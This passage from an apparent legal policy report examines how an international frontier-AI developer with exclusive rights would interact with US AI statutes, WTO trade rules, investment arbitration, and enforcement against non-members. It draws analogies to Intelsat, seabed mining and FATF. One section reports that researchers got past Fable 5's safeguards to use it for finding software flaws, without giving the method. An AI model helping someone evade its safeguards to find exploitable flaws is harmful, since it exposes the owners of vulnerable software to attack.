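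Whether the patient could sue the developer depends on its immunity. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that international organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activity in the United States. The Indian villagers who won that ruling later lost their case because the conduct they complained of had happened mostly in India. The developer would similarly argue that it made its mistakes in Singapore. The treaty could also give it wider immunity than the American statute does.

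California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would not compensate her. They require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

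### Laws that define developers by revenue

SB 53 applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators wanted to spare start-ups and did not have a treaty body in mind. The international developer might receive $20 billion from member states over three years, spend $15 billion of it on AI, and give its models to national operators free of charge. It would then be the world's only lawful frontier developer, yet it might have no revenue. Whether SB 53's main duties applied to it would depend on whether the members' contributions counted as revenue.

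If they did not, the developer would escape SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework. At the federal level, the Great American AI Act draft defines a frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue the year before, so none of its duties would apply to the developer. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue test for its lowest tier, where developers must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Developers in its upper tiers must also undergo audits, and those tiers depend on both spending and revenue. The developer would meet the top tier's spending test of at least $10 billion over three years but fail its revenue test of more than $5 billion.

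The same definitions have a second gap, because SB 53 and both federal texts cover only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. If the international developer trained a model with 5×10^25 FLOP, these laws would not require any reports about it, even though it would be illegal for anyone else to make. Congress could close both gaps by naming the developer in the statute.

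The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would be more useful. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer violate it. An American operator that kept running the model would risk a penalty of $10 million a day, even if the developer were immune.

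Neither the Great American AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, then split it into separate bills. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

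The July version would bar states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November, and the bill will lapse in January unless it passes first. The Chicago patient's lawsuit would survive under both released texts, because they leave general tort law unchanged.

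### Access to the models and compensation for harm

Opponents of national vetoes argue that such vetoes would undo the bargain behind the monopoly. Members give up frontier models of their own in return for a share of the international developer's, so a country whose regulator blocked one of those models would have no rival model to use instead. The European Union's experience with genetically modified crops shows how quickly members can abandon a common approval. In 2015 the Union let them opt out of growing crops it had approved, and 17 of the 28 did so for their whole territory.

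Most of the loss from a refusal falls on the country that refuses, and its voters can complain. The case against letting a country refuse deployment is much stronger for the host country, whose veto could stop deployment everywhere, and for a member that withholds approval to win something unrelated, such as a seat on the developer's board. The treaty could limit refusals to grounds of safety and legal rights, and require written reasons by a deadline. Members without a capable regulator could adopt another country's decision, much as many countries now rely on the World Health Organization's checks of medicines.

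The Lyon case suggests that people injured by a model could still sue someone if its developer were immune, as long as a solvent operator or hospital in their own country is liable. But immunity would shift the cost to a company that cannot see how the developer trained the model and is not allowed to retrain it. Insurers could charge so much for that risk that operators in small countries would withdraw, leaving hospitals there without a model. Immunity could therefore harm benefit sharing as much as a veto would.

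A compensation fund would deal with much of this. When vaccine makers wanted protection from lawsuits during the Covid-19 pandemic, the COVAX programme set up no-fault compensation for people in 92 poorer countries, funded by a small levy on each dose. The AI developer could pay a similar levy on the use of its models, and the fund would reimburse operators when the fault lay in the model. Article 15 of ITER's agreement contains a weaker version of the idea. It obliges the organization to compensate people for damage when it is legally liable, while letting it keep its immunity.

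A fund would also make the immunity easier to defend in Europe. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity from two workers' claims, largely because they could have taken their dispute to the agency's own appeals board.

Divided control, with a fund and a liable operator in each country, looks like the best of the three arrangements. Members could refuse particular uses without blocking the model for everyone, and patients could sue in their own country. The fund could cover overdoses and wrongful loan refusals, but not a disaster that killed thousands of people in several countries. For that risk, members would have to rely on the hold points before release.

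## World Trade Organization rules and a state-backed monopoly

A country that admits the international developer's models and bars everyone else's is restricting trade. The United States, China, the EU and its member states, and most other countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements limit how members may shut out foreign goods and services. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. Any WTO member can file a complaint against another, and a member outside the AI treaty would have a reason to do so if its companies lost customers.

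### What counts as trade

| Activity | How WTO law classes it | Main rules at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exporting AI chips | Goods | GATT Article XI |
| Selling weights on a disk | Probably goods | GATT Article XI |
| Selling weights as a download | Disputed | GATT or GATS |
| Renting out chips, or selling access to a model | Services | GATS Articles II, XVI and XVII |
| Training a model for one's own use | Probably no trade | None |

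Under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), trade in services means supplying a service, for example across a border or through a branch in the customer's country. A bank that trains a fraud-detection model for its own use isn't supplying a service, so a foreign government would have little basis for complaint if a training ban stopped it. But GATS counts producing a service as part of supplying it, so the ban would restrict the supply of services by a company that planned to sell access to the finished model. A laboratory in Tokyo that trains models for its American parent for a fee also supplies a service, namely research.

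GATS does not cover services that a government supplies neither commercially nor in competition with anyone. If the international developer gave its models away and had no competitors, its work might fall outside the agreement. GATS would still cover the ban on other developers, because they sell commercially.

### A total ban as a quota of zero

According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, some duties under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) apply to almost every service, but the duties to give foreign companies market access and equal treatment with local ones apply only in sectors where a WTO member has made a commitment. Many rich countries made such commitments for computer services in the 1990s. These do not mention AI, but a WTO panel would probably read them to cover it. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body read a Chinese commitment on distributing sound recordings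 to cover music sent over the internet.

Where a country has made a commitment, Article XVI forbids it to limit the number of suppliers through quotas, monopolies or exclusive suppliers. In the leading case, *US–Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda, which had an online betting industry, challenged three American federal laws that banned remote gambling. The United States replied that its laws contained no numbers and so could not be quotas. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument, reasoning that a total ban limits the number of suppliers to zero, which is a quantity.

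Many lawyers have criticized this ruling. Regan (2007) argues in *A Gambling Paradox* that a ban that treats local and foreign companies alike is not a quota. Irwin and Weiler (2008) point out in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* that a similar measure on goods would have come under GATT Article III, which requires equal treatment of imported and local products. A commentary from the American Society of International Law warns that even a rule about how companies deliver a service, such as face to face only, can become a forbidden quota.

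The dispute over *US–Gambling* matters more for the MIRI draft than for MAGIC. A law implementing the MIRI draft would ban frontier training for everybody, which breaches Article XVI only if a ban counts as a quota of zero. A law implementing MAGIC would reserve the work to one supplier, and Article XVI explicitly lists monopolies.

Article XVI also forbids limits on the total output of a service, but a footnote exempts limits on inputs. Governments might argue that a cap of 10^24 FLOP is exempt because computation is an input. The footnote does not apply to limits on the number of suppliers, so the monopoly would still breach the article.

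### Exclusive rights and a supplier without a nationality

Under GATS, a monopoly supplier is the only supplier that a government has authorised, formally or in effect, in the relevant market. Whether the developer is a monopoly supplier would therefore depend on how the market was defined. It plainly would be one if the market included only new frontier models, but not if the market included all AI models, because it would then compete with DeepSeek-R1 and other older models that remain on sale.

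Article VIII lets a government create a monopoly in a sector it has opened. The government must notify the WTO at least three months before the exclusive right takes effect and negotiate compensation, usually better access to another market, with the countries that lose trade. The United States used the same procedure to withdraw its commitment on gambling after losing a WTO dispute to Antigua. For the AI treaty, the procedure would be slow and perhaps expensive, but it would settle the market access problem without an argument about safety.

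An international monopoly on frontier AI could be challenged under the equal treatment rules of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Article II obliges each WTO member to treat services from another member no less favourably than similar services from any other country. The international developer would belong to no country, but GATS identifies a service mainly by the territory it comes from, so models run on servers in Singapore would count as Singaporean services. If Japan admitted them and barred a similar Brazilian model, Brazil could argue that Japan favoured Singapore. If the developer worked through a Japanese operator instead, Brazil could argue that Japan favoured a local company, which Article XVII forbids in sectors that Japan has opened.

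Japan would answer that it treats all unauthorized models alike, including Japanese ones, but that may not be enough. In a 2016 case about Argentina's rules for financial companies from certain tax havens, the Appellate Body held that a government's regulatory reasons count only as part of a defence, not when deciding whether it treated suppliers equally.

Article XI of GATT forbids bans and quotas on exports as well as imports, so treaty members that refused to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty would need an exception. China complained at the WTO in December 2022 about American controls on chip exports, and the United States replied that the WTO cannot judge national security decisions. The complaint has not led to a ruling.

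GATT Article XVII covers state enterprises and any enterprise to which a government gives exclusive privileges. These enterprises may not discriminate between countries when they buy imports or sell exports, and they must base those decisions on commercial considerations. If the developer's board agreed to buy only American chips in return for American membership, China could complain on behalf of its own chip makers. The article was not written for an enterprise that a hundred governments own together, so each member might deny responsibility for the board's choice.

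### Public order and the protection of life

A country that has breached GATS can defend itself under Article XIV. It must show that its measure is necessary for a listed purpose, such as keeping public order or protecting human life. It must then show that it does not apply the measure as a means of "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade.

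The United States passed the first test in *US–Gambling* because the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that remote gambling raised public order concerns and that the three US laws were necessary to address them. The lower panel had objected that the United States refused to consult Antigua first, but the Appellate Body held that necessity did not depend on consultation. By the same reasoning, a treaty member would not have to negotiate with every outside country before passing its ban.

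Proving that a monopoly is necessary to protect life would be harder than proving that AI is dangerous, because the complaining country would propose strict licences as an alternative that restricts trade less. *EC–Asbestos* (2001) helps the defence. Canada argued that France could have allowed the controlled use of asbestos instead of banning it. The Appellate Body ruled that France could aim to stop the health risk altogether, and that controlled use would not achieve this. It also let governments rely in good faith on a minority scientific view from qualified and respected sources. A treaty member would need that part of the ruling because experts disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control.

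The United States lost *US–Gambling* on the second test. Its defence had otherwise succeeded, but its Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and it could not show that foreign companies had the same right. A treaty member would have the same problem if it exempted its defence contractors from the training ban and then let them sell models to civilian customers.

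Antigua also named four American betting companies that had escaped prosecution. The Appellate Body found this evidence insufficient, because a few cases prove little unless judges know how many suppliers exist and why prosecutors did not charge some of them. Frontier AI has so few developers that four unprosecuted companies could be most of the national industry, so similar evidence might succeed in a dispute over AI.

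### How panels read the security exceptions

GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV bis let a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including when the action relates to military supplies or nuclear materials, or is taken during war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that this wording makes each government the sole judge of whether its actions qualify.

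A WTO panel first ruled on the security exception in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and other countries. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and described an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. A government chooses its own security interests but must state them in good faith, and in more detail the further the situation is from war. Its measures must also have some plausible connection with the emergency. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine plainly amounted to an emergency.

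In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the same national security defence for American tariffs on steel and aluminium. Trump had imposed the tariffs in 2018, arguing that imports weakened industries the armed forces needed. The panels found that a worldwide surplus of steel was not an emergency in international relations. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed.

A ban on frontier training passed in calm times would resemble the steel tariffs more than the Russian blockade. Losing control of an AI system may be far more dangerous than surplus steel, but a danger that might arrive in ten years is not obviously an emergency between states today. The defence would be much stronger if a non-member government were racing to build superintelligence and the treaty's members had begun to treat it as a threat.

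Another clause in both agreements protects action that a country takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security. Action under the example treaty would not qualify, since the Charter does not oblige countries to follow that treaty. Action under a binding Security Council order modelled on Resolution 1540 would qualify if the order required countries to bar unauthorized models. Permission from the Council would probably not be enough, because the clause covers only obligations.

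### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments already treat AI models differently by country of origin. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and Australia removed it from government devices soon afterwards. Both actions are easy to defend under GATS, which allows measures necessary to protect personal data and exempts what governments buy for their own use from its main market rules.

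On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to its two newest models, inside or outside the country, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, had been available only to selected partners. Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, had been available to anyone. The department threatened criminal and civil penalties in its letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

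Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws, though the company had an interest in that result. On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

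Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful even under American rules. Someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, and the department had classed cloud computing as a service outside its export controls. The department may answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

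The WTO agreements would have given foreign customers little help. *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the trade monitor Global Trade Alert, rates the measure "certainly harmful", but GATS has no equivalent of GATT Article XI's general rule against export bans, and its market access rules protect sellers rather than customers. A foreign consultancy competing in the United States with an approved organisation might have claimed unequal treatment, but only for the few days when its rival had Mythos 5 and it did not.

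The international developer would face the same danger from its host. Had its laboratory been in the United States, the US government could have cut off hospitals in every other member state from its models for almost three weeks with a single letter. WTO law is unlikely to protect the other members, so the treaty should forbid the host from applying export controls to models that the treaty body has approved for release.

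### Conflict diamonds and ozone

In 2003 a group of countries launched the Kimberley Process to stop rebel armies from paying for wars with diamonds. Participants certify their rough diamonds and refuse to trade them with countries outside the scheme. This refusal appears to breach GATT's rules on equal treatment and trade bans, so several participants asked the WTO for a waiver, which temporarily exempts members from a rule. The WTO granted it in May 2003, backdated it to January and has renewed it several times.

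A waiver for the AI treaty would remove most of the legal risk, but it needs the votes of three quarters of WTO members, who in practice decide by consensus. The Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds received a waiver, but it already included nearly all the important diamond traders. The countries most likely to stay outside an AI treaty are those that hope to build frontier models, and any of them could object to a waiver.

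The Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade with non-members without a WTO waiver. From 1990 they banned imports of ozone-damaging chemicals from countries outside the protocol. They later banned exports of the chemicals to those countries and imports from them of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. No country challenged these bans at the WTO, and every UN member now belongs to the protocol. Some economists attribute much of this membership to the bans, because countries that stayed out lost markets. Finke expects the members of an AI agreement to put similar pressure on outsiders to join.

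Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, and decided that this was not feasible. Members of an AI treaty could likewise ban services that run an unauthorized model but allow programs that such a model helped write. The protocol also let its members trade with an outside country that could show it followed the same limits. A similar clause would make the AI treaty easier to defend at the WTO, since the ban would depend on what a country did and not on whether it had signed.

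The Appellate Body made a similar distinction when the United States barred shrimp from countries whose fishing boats harmed sea turtles. In 1998 it rejected the American rules, partly because they forced other countries to adopt nearly the same programme as the United States. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that let those countries protect turtles in their own way. Treaty members should therefore bar only models that exceed the limit, not all AI from countries outside the treaty.

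### A complaint by Brazil against Japan

Suppose Japan joins the example treaty and Brazil does not. A company in São Paulo trains a model with 3×10^24 FLOP and sells access to Japanese firms for $50 million a year. Japan then makes it a crime to run an unauthorized model in the course of business, and the company loses these customers. The example treaty does not require this law, but Japan considers it necessary to enforce the monopoly.

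Brazil must first ask for consultations, which usually last up to 60 days. If they fail, Japan can delay a panel of judges by about a month but cannot prevent it. The panel would probably take more than a year. Japan could not simply cite the AI treaty, because Brazil never accepted it and panels apply WTO law. Japan would probably lose on market access and equal treatment, so the outcome would depend on its defence.

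Japan should be able to show that it acted to protect life. Brazil's best reply would be that Japanese companies could still use older models such as DeepSeek-R1, while the law banned a Brazilian model trained with less computation than R1. Japan could answer that nobody can recall published weights, and that newer models do more with the same computation. The first reason is weak for businesses, because the government could order them to stop using R1. Japan would probably win if it also barred the commercial use of old models above the limit, or exempted them only for a short period. If it kept the exemption indefinitely, the case would be close.

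Either side could then appeal, but the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear a case since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 without restoring it. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal "into the void", which stops the ruling from taking effect, as the United States did with the steel rulings. Japan and Brazil, however, belong with the EU, China, Britain and others to an interim arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals. Its first appeal, about Colombian duties on frozen chips, finished within 90 days in 2022. If the defendant were the United States, which has not joined, Brazil could win before the panel and still get no binding ruling.

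If Brazil won, Japan would get a reasonable time to change its law, normally no more than 15 months, and would owe nothing for past losses. If Japan refused, Brazil could restrict Japanese trade worth about as much as its own loss, here $50 million a year. In its dispute with the United States over online gambling, Antigua asked for $3.4 billion a year, and the arbitrators allowed $21 million. A rich country that believed a monopoly was preventing a catastrophe would readily accept losses of that size.

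The process could take three years. By then better algorithms would probably have made the Brazilian model obsolete, so the company would have lost its market whatever the judges decided. Brazil might retaliate at once without seeking WTO approval. The larger risk for the treaty is therefore a trade war with several outside countries. A waiver or a compensation deal agreed in advance would do more to prevent that than a good legal defence.

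### Claims by foreign investors

Only governments can bring complaints under WTO law. But investment treaties, usually between two countries, let a foreign investor take a government to arbitration and claim compensation. An investor in an AI company that the training ban had badly harmed could argue that the state had in effect expropriated its investment, or had treated it unfairly by reversing earlier promises.

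Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power is the closest comparison. In 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's reactors. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011 it reversed the decision and closed eight of them, including two that the Swedish state company Vattenfall partly owned. Vattenfall claimed about €4.7 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investors in energy. The arbitrators never decided the claim, because in 2021 Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion, including about €1.4 billion to Vattenfall, while the reactors stayed closed.

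An AI company's claim would be weaker than Vattenfall's in one respect, because a law had just promised Vattenfall's reactors more years of operation, and no government has promised anyone the right to train larger models. In 2016 arbitrators also rejected the tobacco company Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over its strict rules on cigarette packets, because Uruguay had acted in good faith to protect public health. But investors would stress, as American companies would in a takings case, that Germany did not hand the reactors to a competitor.

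Many of the largest investors could not bring a claim under an investment treaty. The United States has no investment treaty with Britain, France or China that allows such claims, so the American owner of Google DeepMind would have to rely on British courts. The Dutch company ASML, which invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025, could not bring a claim against France, because the EU's Court of Justice has rejected treaty arbitration between EU investors and EU governments since 2018. Investors from countries that do have a treaty with the host country could bring claims that the host country's own citizens could not.

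The AI treaty's members could close this gap among themselves. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, lets its members refuse investors' claims about tobacco control, and a similar clause could cover the training ban. Investors from countries outside the AI treaty could still bring claims under older agreements, which often protect existing investments for ten years or more after a government withdraws from them.

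## When a member's law is missing, weak or contrary to the treaty

A member can fail to meet its obligations under the example treaty in three ways. It can pass no law, as may have happened in the 27 states that have reported no chemical weapons legislation. It can pass a law but not enforce it, for example by creating a chip register and hiring nobody to check the entries. Or it can license activities that the treaty reserves for the international monopoly, such as a local company training above 10^24 FLOP.

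A member that has no law, or whose law lets companies train frontier models under licence, is in breach even if nobody there trains one. Weak enforcement is harder to judge. Suppose Iceland passes a good law and a company in Reykjavik trains an illegal model. No police force catches everyone, so whether Iceland has broken the treaty depends on how much enforcement effort the treaty requires.

### What due diligence requires

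An international tribunal has answered a similar question about seabed mining. The International Seabed Authority, a treaty body, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. It gives a private company a contract only if a member state sponsors the company. In 2010 Nauru, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, was sponsoring a company and feared that an accident could bankrupt the country. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what sponsoring states are responsible for. The tribunal's seabed chamber replied in an advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

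The judges held that a sponsoring state must do its utmost to make its company obey the rules, but does not guarantee that the company will. This duty of due diligence requires the state to adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures, which may include active supervision, and to make the company's obligations enforceable in its domestic legal system. The state may choose the measures as long as they are "reasonably appropriate", but it must keep them in force for the whole contract and review them as standards change.

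A state does not do its duty just by signing contracts with its AI companies, even if the companies promise to stay below 10^24 FLOP. Other parties could not rely on these contracts against the state, and the contracts might be secret, so nobody could check whether the state had done its duty.

The standard rises with the risk. If Iceland had 20,000 H100s on its territory, they could pass the limit in about 14 hours, so Iceland would need far more inspectors than a country with 200. The standard is generally the same for rich and poor states. ITLOS reasoned that companies would otherwise set up in poor countries to get lighter rules, creating sponsoring states "of convenience".

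A sponsoring state owes compensation only if it failed in its own duty and that failure caused the damage. The claimant has to prove the link. If the state was diligent and the company cannot pay, the victims may get nothing, so the judges suggested a trust fund. A failure that causes no damage can still be a breach under general international law.

Many claims about AI would fail because the injured state could not prove causation. If Iceland had hired no inspectors and thieves used the Reykjavik model to shut down hospitals in Spain, Spain would have to show that inspectors would have prevented a 14-hour run. The treaty could instead require a member without a working inspectorate to prove that the run would have happened anyway. The 2011 advisory opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea is not binding, but the tribunal relied on it in 2015 when it described the duties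 of states whose ships fish illegally.

Due diligence addresses companies that escape government control. It helps little when a government itself decides that its companies should compete with the international body, as the United States has done twice.

### Comsat and Intelsat

In 1962 Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, which created Comsat, a private company under federal supervision, to build a global satellite system with other countries. In 1964 a group of governments set up the joint organisation that became Intelsat, with Comsat as its manager and largest shareholder. For about twenty years Intelsat carried nearly all satellite calls and broadcasts between continents outside the Soviet bloc.

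Neither the treaty nor the American statute fully protected this position. Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, a member that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat about technical compatibility and economic harm, but Intelsat could only make a recommendation. Congress had also stated in the 1962 Act that it did not mean to rule out additional systems if the national interest required them.

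In 1983 the company Orion asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to run its own satellites over the Atlantic. Intelsat objected that rivals would take the profitable routes and leave it to serve poor countries. On 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required satellite systems separate from Intelsat. These systems could lease capacity for private networks but could not connect to the public telephone network, and a foreign government had to join the United States in consulting Intelsat. PanAmSat launched the first such satellite in 1988. The United States later lifted the restrictions, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

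Reagan ended an international body's exclusive position without a new statute or withdrawal from the treaty. Few people regret this, because customers gained from the competition and a second satellite company endangered nobody. But a similar national interest clause in an AI statute would let a president license a second frontier developer in the same way. The treaty would therefore have to prohibit other developers outright, as Article 1 does, and members would have to keep such clauses out of their laws.

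### American licences for the international seabed

The Seabed Authority has a stronger claim than Intelsat had, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives it control of all mining beyond national waters. But the United States has never joined the Convention, so American companies apply instead under the U.S. Congress's *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* (1980). The Act forbids American citizens to explore or mine the deep seabed unless they have permission from the United States, from a country that recognises American licences, or under a treaty in force for the United States.

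Congress meant the Act to last only until the Convention bound the country. From that date, officials would no longer be able to issue any licence that conflicted with the Convention. This clause resembles section 8 of the Atomic Energy Act, and neither has ever applied. The Senate has not approved the Convention, so the interim law is still in place after 46 years.

It mattered little until recently. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued four exploration licences in 1984, and Lockheed Martin still holds two of them. In April 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA, to speed up its reviews, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025). Shortly afterwards The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through a new American subsidiary. Its other subsidiaries had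 obtained contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, and one of them is the company whose plans had worried Nauru in 2010.

By early December 2026 nobody had an American permit to mine. NOAA had certified one of The Metals Company's applications, for exploration only, which means it accepted the company's finances, technology and plans but had not yet granted a licence. Two conservation groups sued over the certification because NOAA had not let the public see the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The suit relies on the 1980 Act, so it will not decide whether the United States may license mining on the international seabed at all.

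The company's other application combines an exploration licence with a permit for commercial recovery. NOAA declared it complete in August (NOAA, *Deep Seabed Mining*, 2026) and expects to decide on certification by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). An environmental review and another round of public comments would follow (PJ Media, *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track*, 2026). A NOAA official told an industry conference that the first recovery permit would come within 12 months (Van Dyke, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*).

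Other companies have followed. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, by Alberts and Alegría, found that in the part of the Pacific that interests miners most, the areas companies hold or seek under American law cover about half as much seabed as those under contract with the Authority. Some of the areas overlap. The American government argues that mining is a freedom of the high seas, which the Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute. They can cite the American vote in 1970 for a UN resolution that called seabed minerals the common heritage of mankind, although Congress wrote in the 1980 Act that it expected a later treaty to define the phrase.

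PJ Media reports that The Metals Company is looking for processing plants overseas. The Convention forbids the Authority's members to recognise rights to minerals that companies obtain outside its system, so members could still refuse to let the metal in, much as members of an AI treaty could refuse unauthorized models.

Canada is a member of the International Seabed Authority, but it could argue that it has no duty to control The Metals Company. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read that duty as one that falls on sponsoring states, and Canada has not sponsored the company. An AI treaty should base the duty on a company's nationality or ownership, because a firm that trains illegally abroad will not have asked its home government to sponsor it.

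A country that licenses frontier training now, while it waits for a treaty, could end up with a similarly outdated law. An expiry date would at least force the legislature to vote again to keep it.

### Peer review and the grey list

Governments can also press one another to change their criminal laws without going to court. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its 40 recommendations, which include criminalizing money laundering and terrorist financing, are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them.

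In a mutual evaluation, officials from other countries read a country's laws and visit it. They grade its rules against each FATF recommendation and its results in 11 areas, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. A country that does badly normally gets a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF can put it on the grey list, a public list of countries that have agreed to fix their failings by set dates. The FATF also has a blacklist, which includes North Korea and Iran, and asks other countries to protect themselves against those on it.

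The FATF marks a country's laws separately from its enforcement of them. South Africa rushed through amendments to five statutes in December 2022, but the FATF still put it on the grey list two months later because it also wanted more investigations and prosecutions. South Africa came off the list in October 2025. Iceland, whose chemical weapons law is still incomplete, spent only a year on the grey list, from October 2019.

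Economists disagree about how much listing costs a country. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP on average. An earlier study of bank flows by Donato Masciandaro and two colleagues found no general effect. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so any estimate is uncertain. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listing made countries more likely to pass laws against financing terrorism, mainly because banks and investors react to the list.

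Critics reply that many of these laws exist mostly on paper. By the FATF's own count in 2022, 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% ten years earlier, but results lagged far behind. Some governments have also used the FATF's recommendations as an excuse to harass charities. Powerful countries get gentler treatment. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest mark for its rules on finding out who owns companies, but the FATF never put it on the grey list.

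Peer review of AI laws would need an equivalent to the banks that put pressure on countries listed for weak money-laundering laws. Members could agree to require chip makers to get a special licence before selling to any country listed for weak AI laws. This would put strong pressure on Iceland, whose data centres buy all their chips abroad, but little on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

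### A company that moves to a non-member

Suppose Canada has joined the example treaty and enforces it well. A Toronto company with 80 engineers closes its office, opens a subsidiary in Brazil, which has not joined, and installs 5,000 H100s there. The subsidiary can pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days.

Brazil has broken no promise. Canada probably hasn't either, because due diligence does not oblige it to keep engineers at home, and its constitution gives citizens the right to leave. Canada would probably notice the move because, according to Barnett, few researchers can advance the frontier. He adds that governments could regularly interview these researchers to check on them, but not those who moved to a country that refused to cooperate.

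A Canadian offence for citizens who train frontier models abroad would not cover the company's foreign engineers or its Brazilian subsidiary. The American seabed Act has a better definition for companies, treating a foreign firm as American if Americans have a controlling interest through shares, shared directors or contracts. Canada could copy this, but the founders could then avoid the law by selling control to Brazilian investors.

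Proving the offence would be hard because the logs and most witnesses would be in Brazil, where Canadian police cannot search. Since 1997, Canada has had a law against sexual offences that its citizens commit against children abroad. It has led to only a handful of convictions, even though police in the other country usually want to help. Brazil would have no reason to help convict people for work that is lawful there.

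Export controls would do more, because so few companies make advanced chips. If members refused to sell to Brazil, the 5,000 chips would be hard to replace. Controls can also apply to skills. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, and many left their jobs there. But Canada cannot remove knowledge an engineer already has, and chips already in Brazil would keep working for years. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. He thinks members could manage a few uncooperative states through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, unless those states held large numbers of untracked chips.

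Without a matching law, extradition would fail at the start, because countries normally hand people over only for acts that are crimes in both places. Brazil's constitution also forbids extraditing native-born Brazilians. The wording of a charge can matter too. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Her lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions on Iran, which Canada did not share. A judge let it continue in 2020 because prosecutors had charged her with fraud, a crime in both countries. China detained two Canadians for almost three years while the case went on, and Meng went home in 2021 after a deal with the prosecutors.

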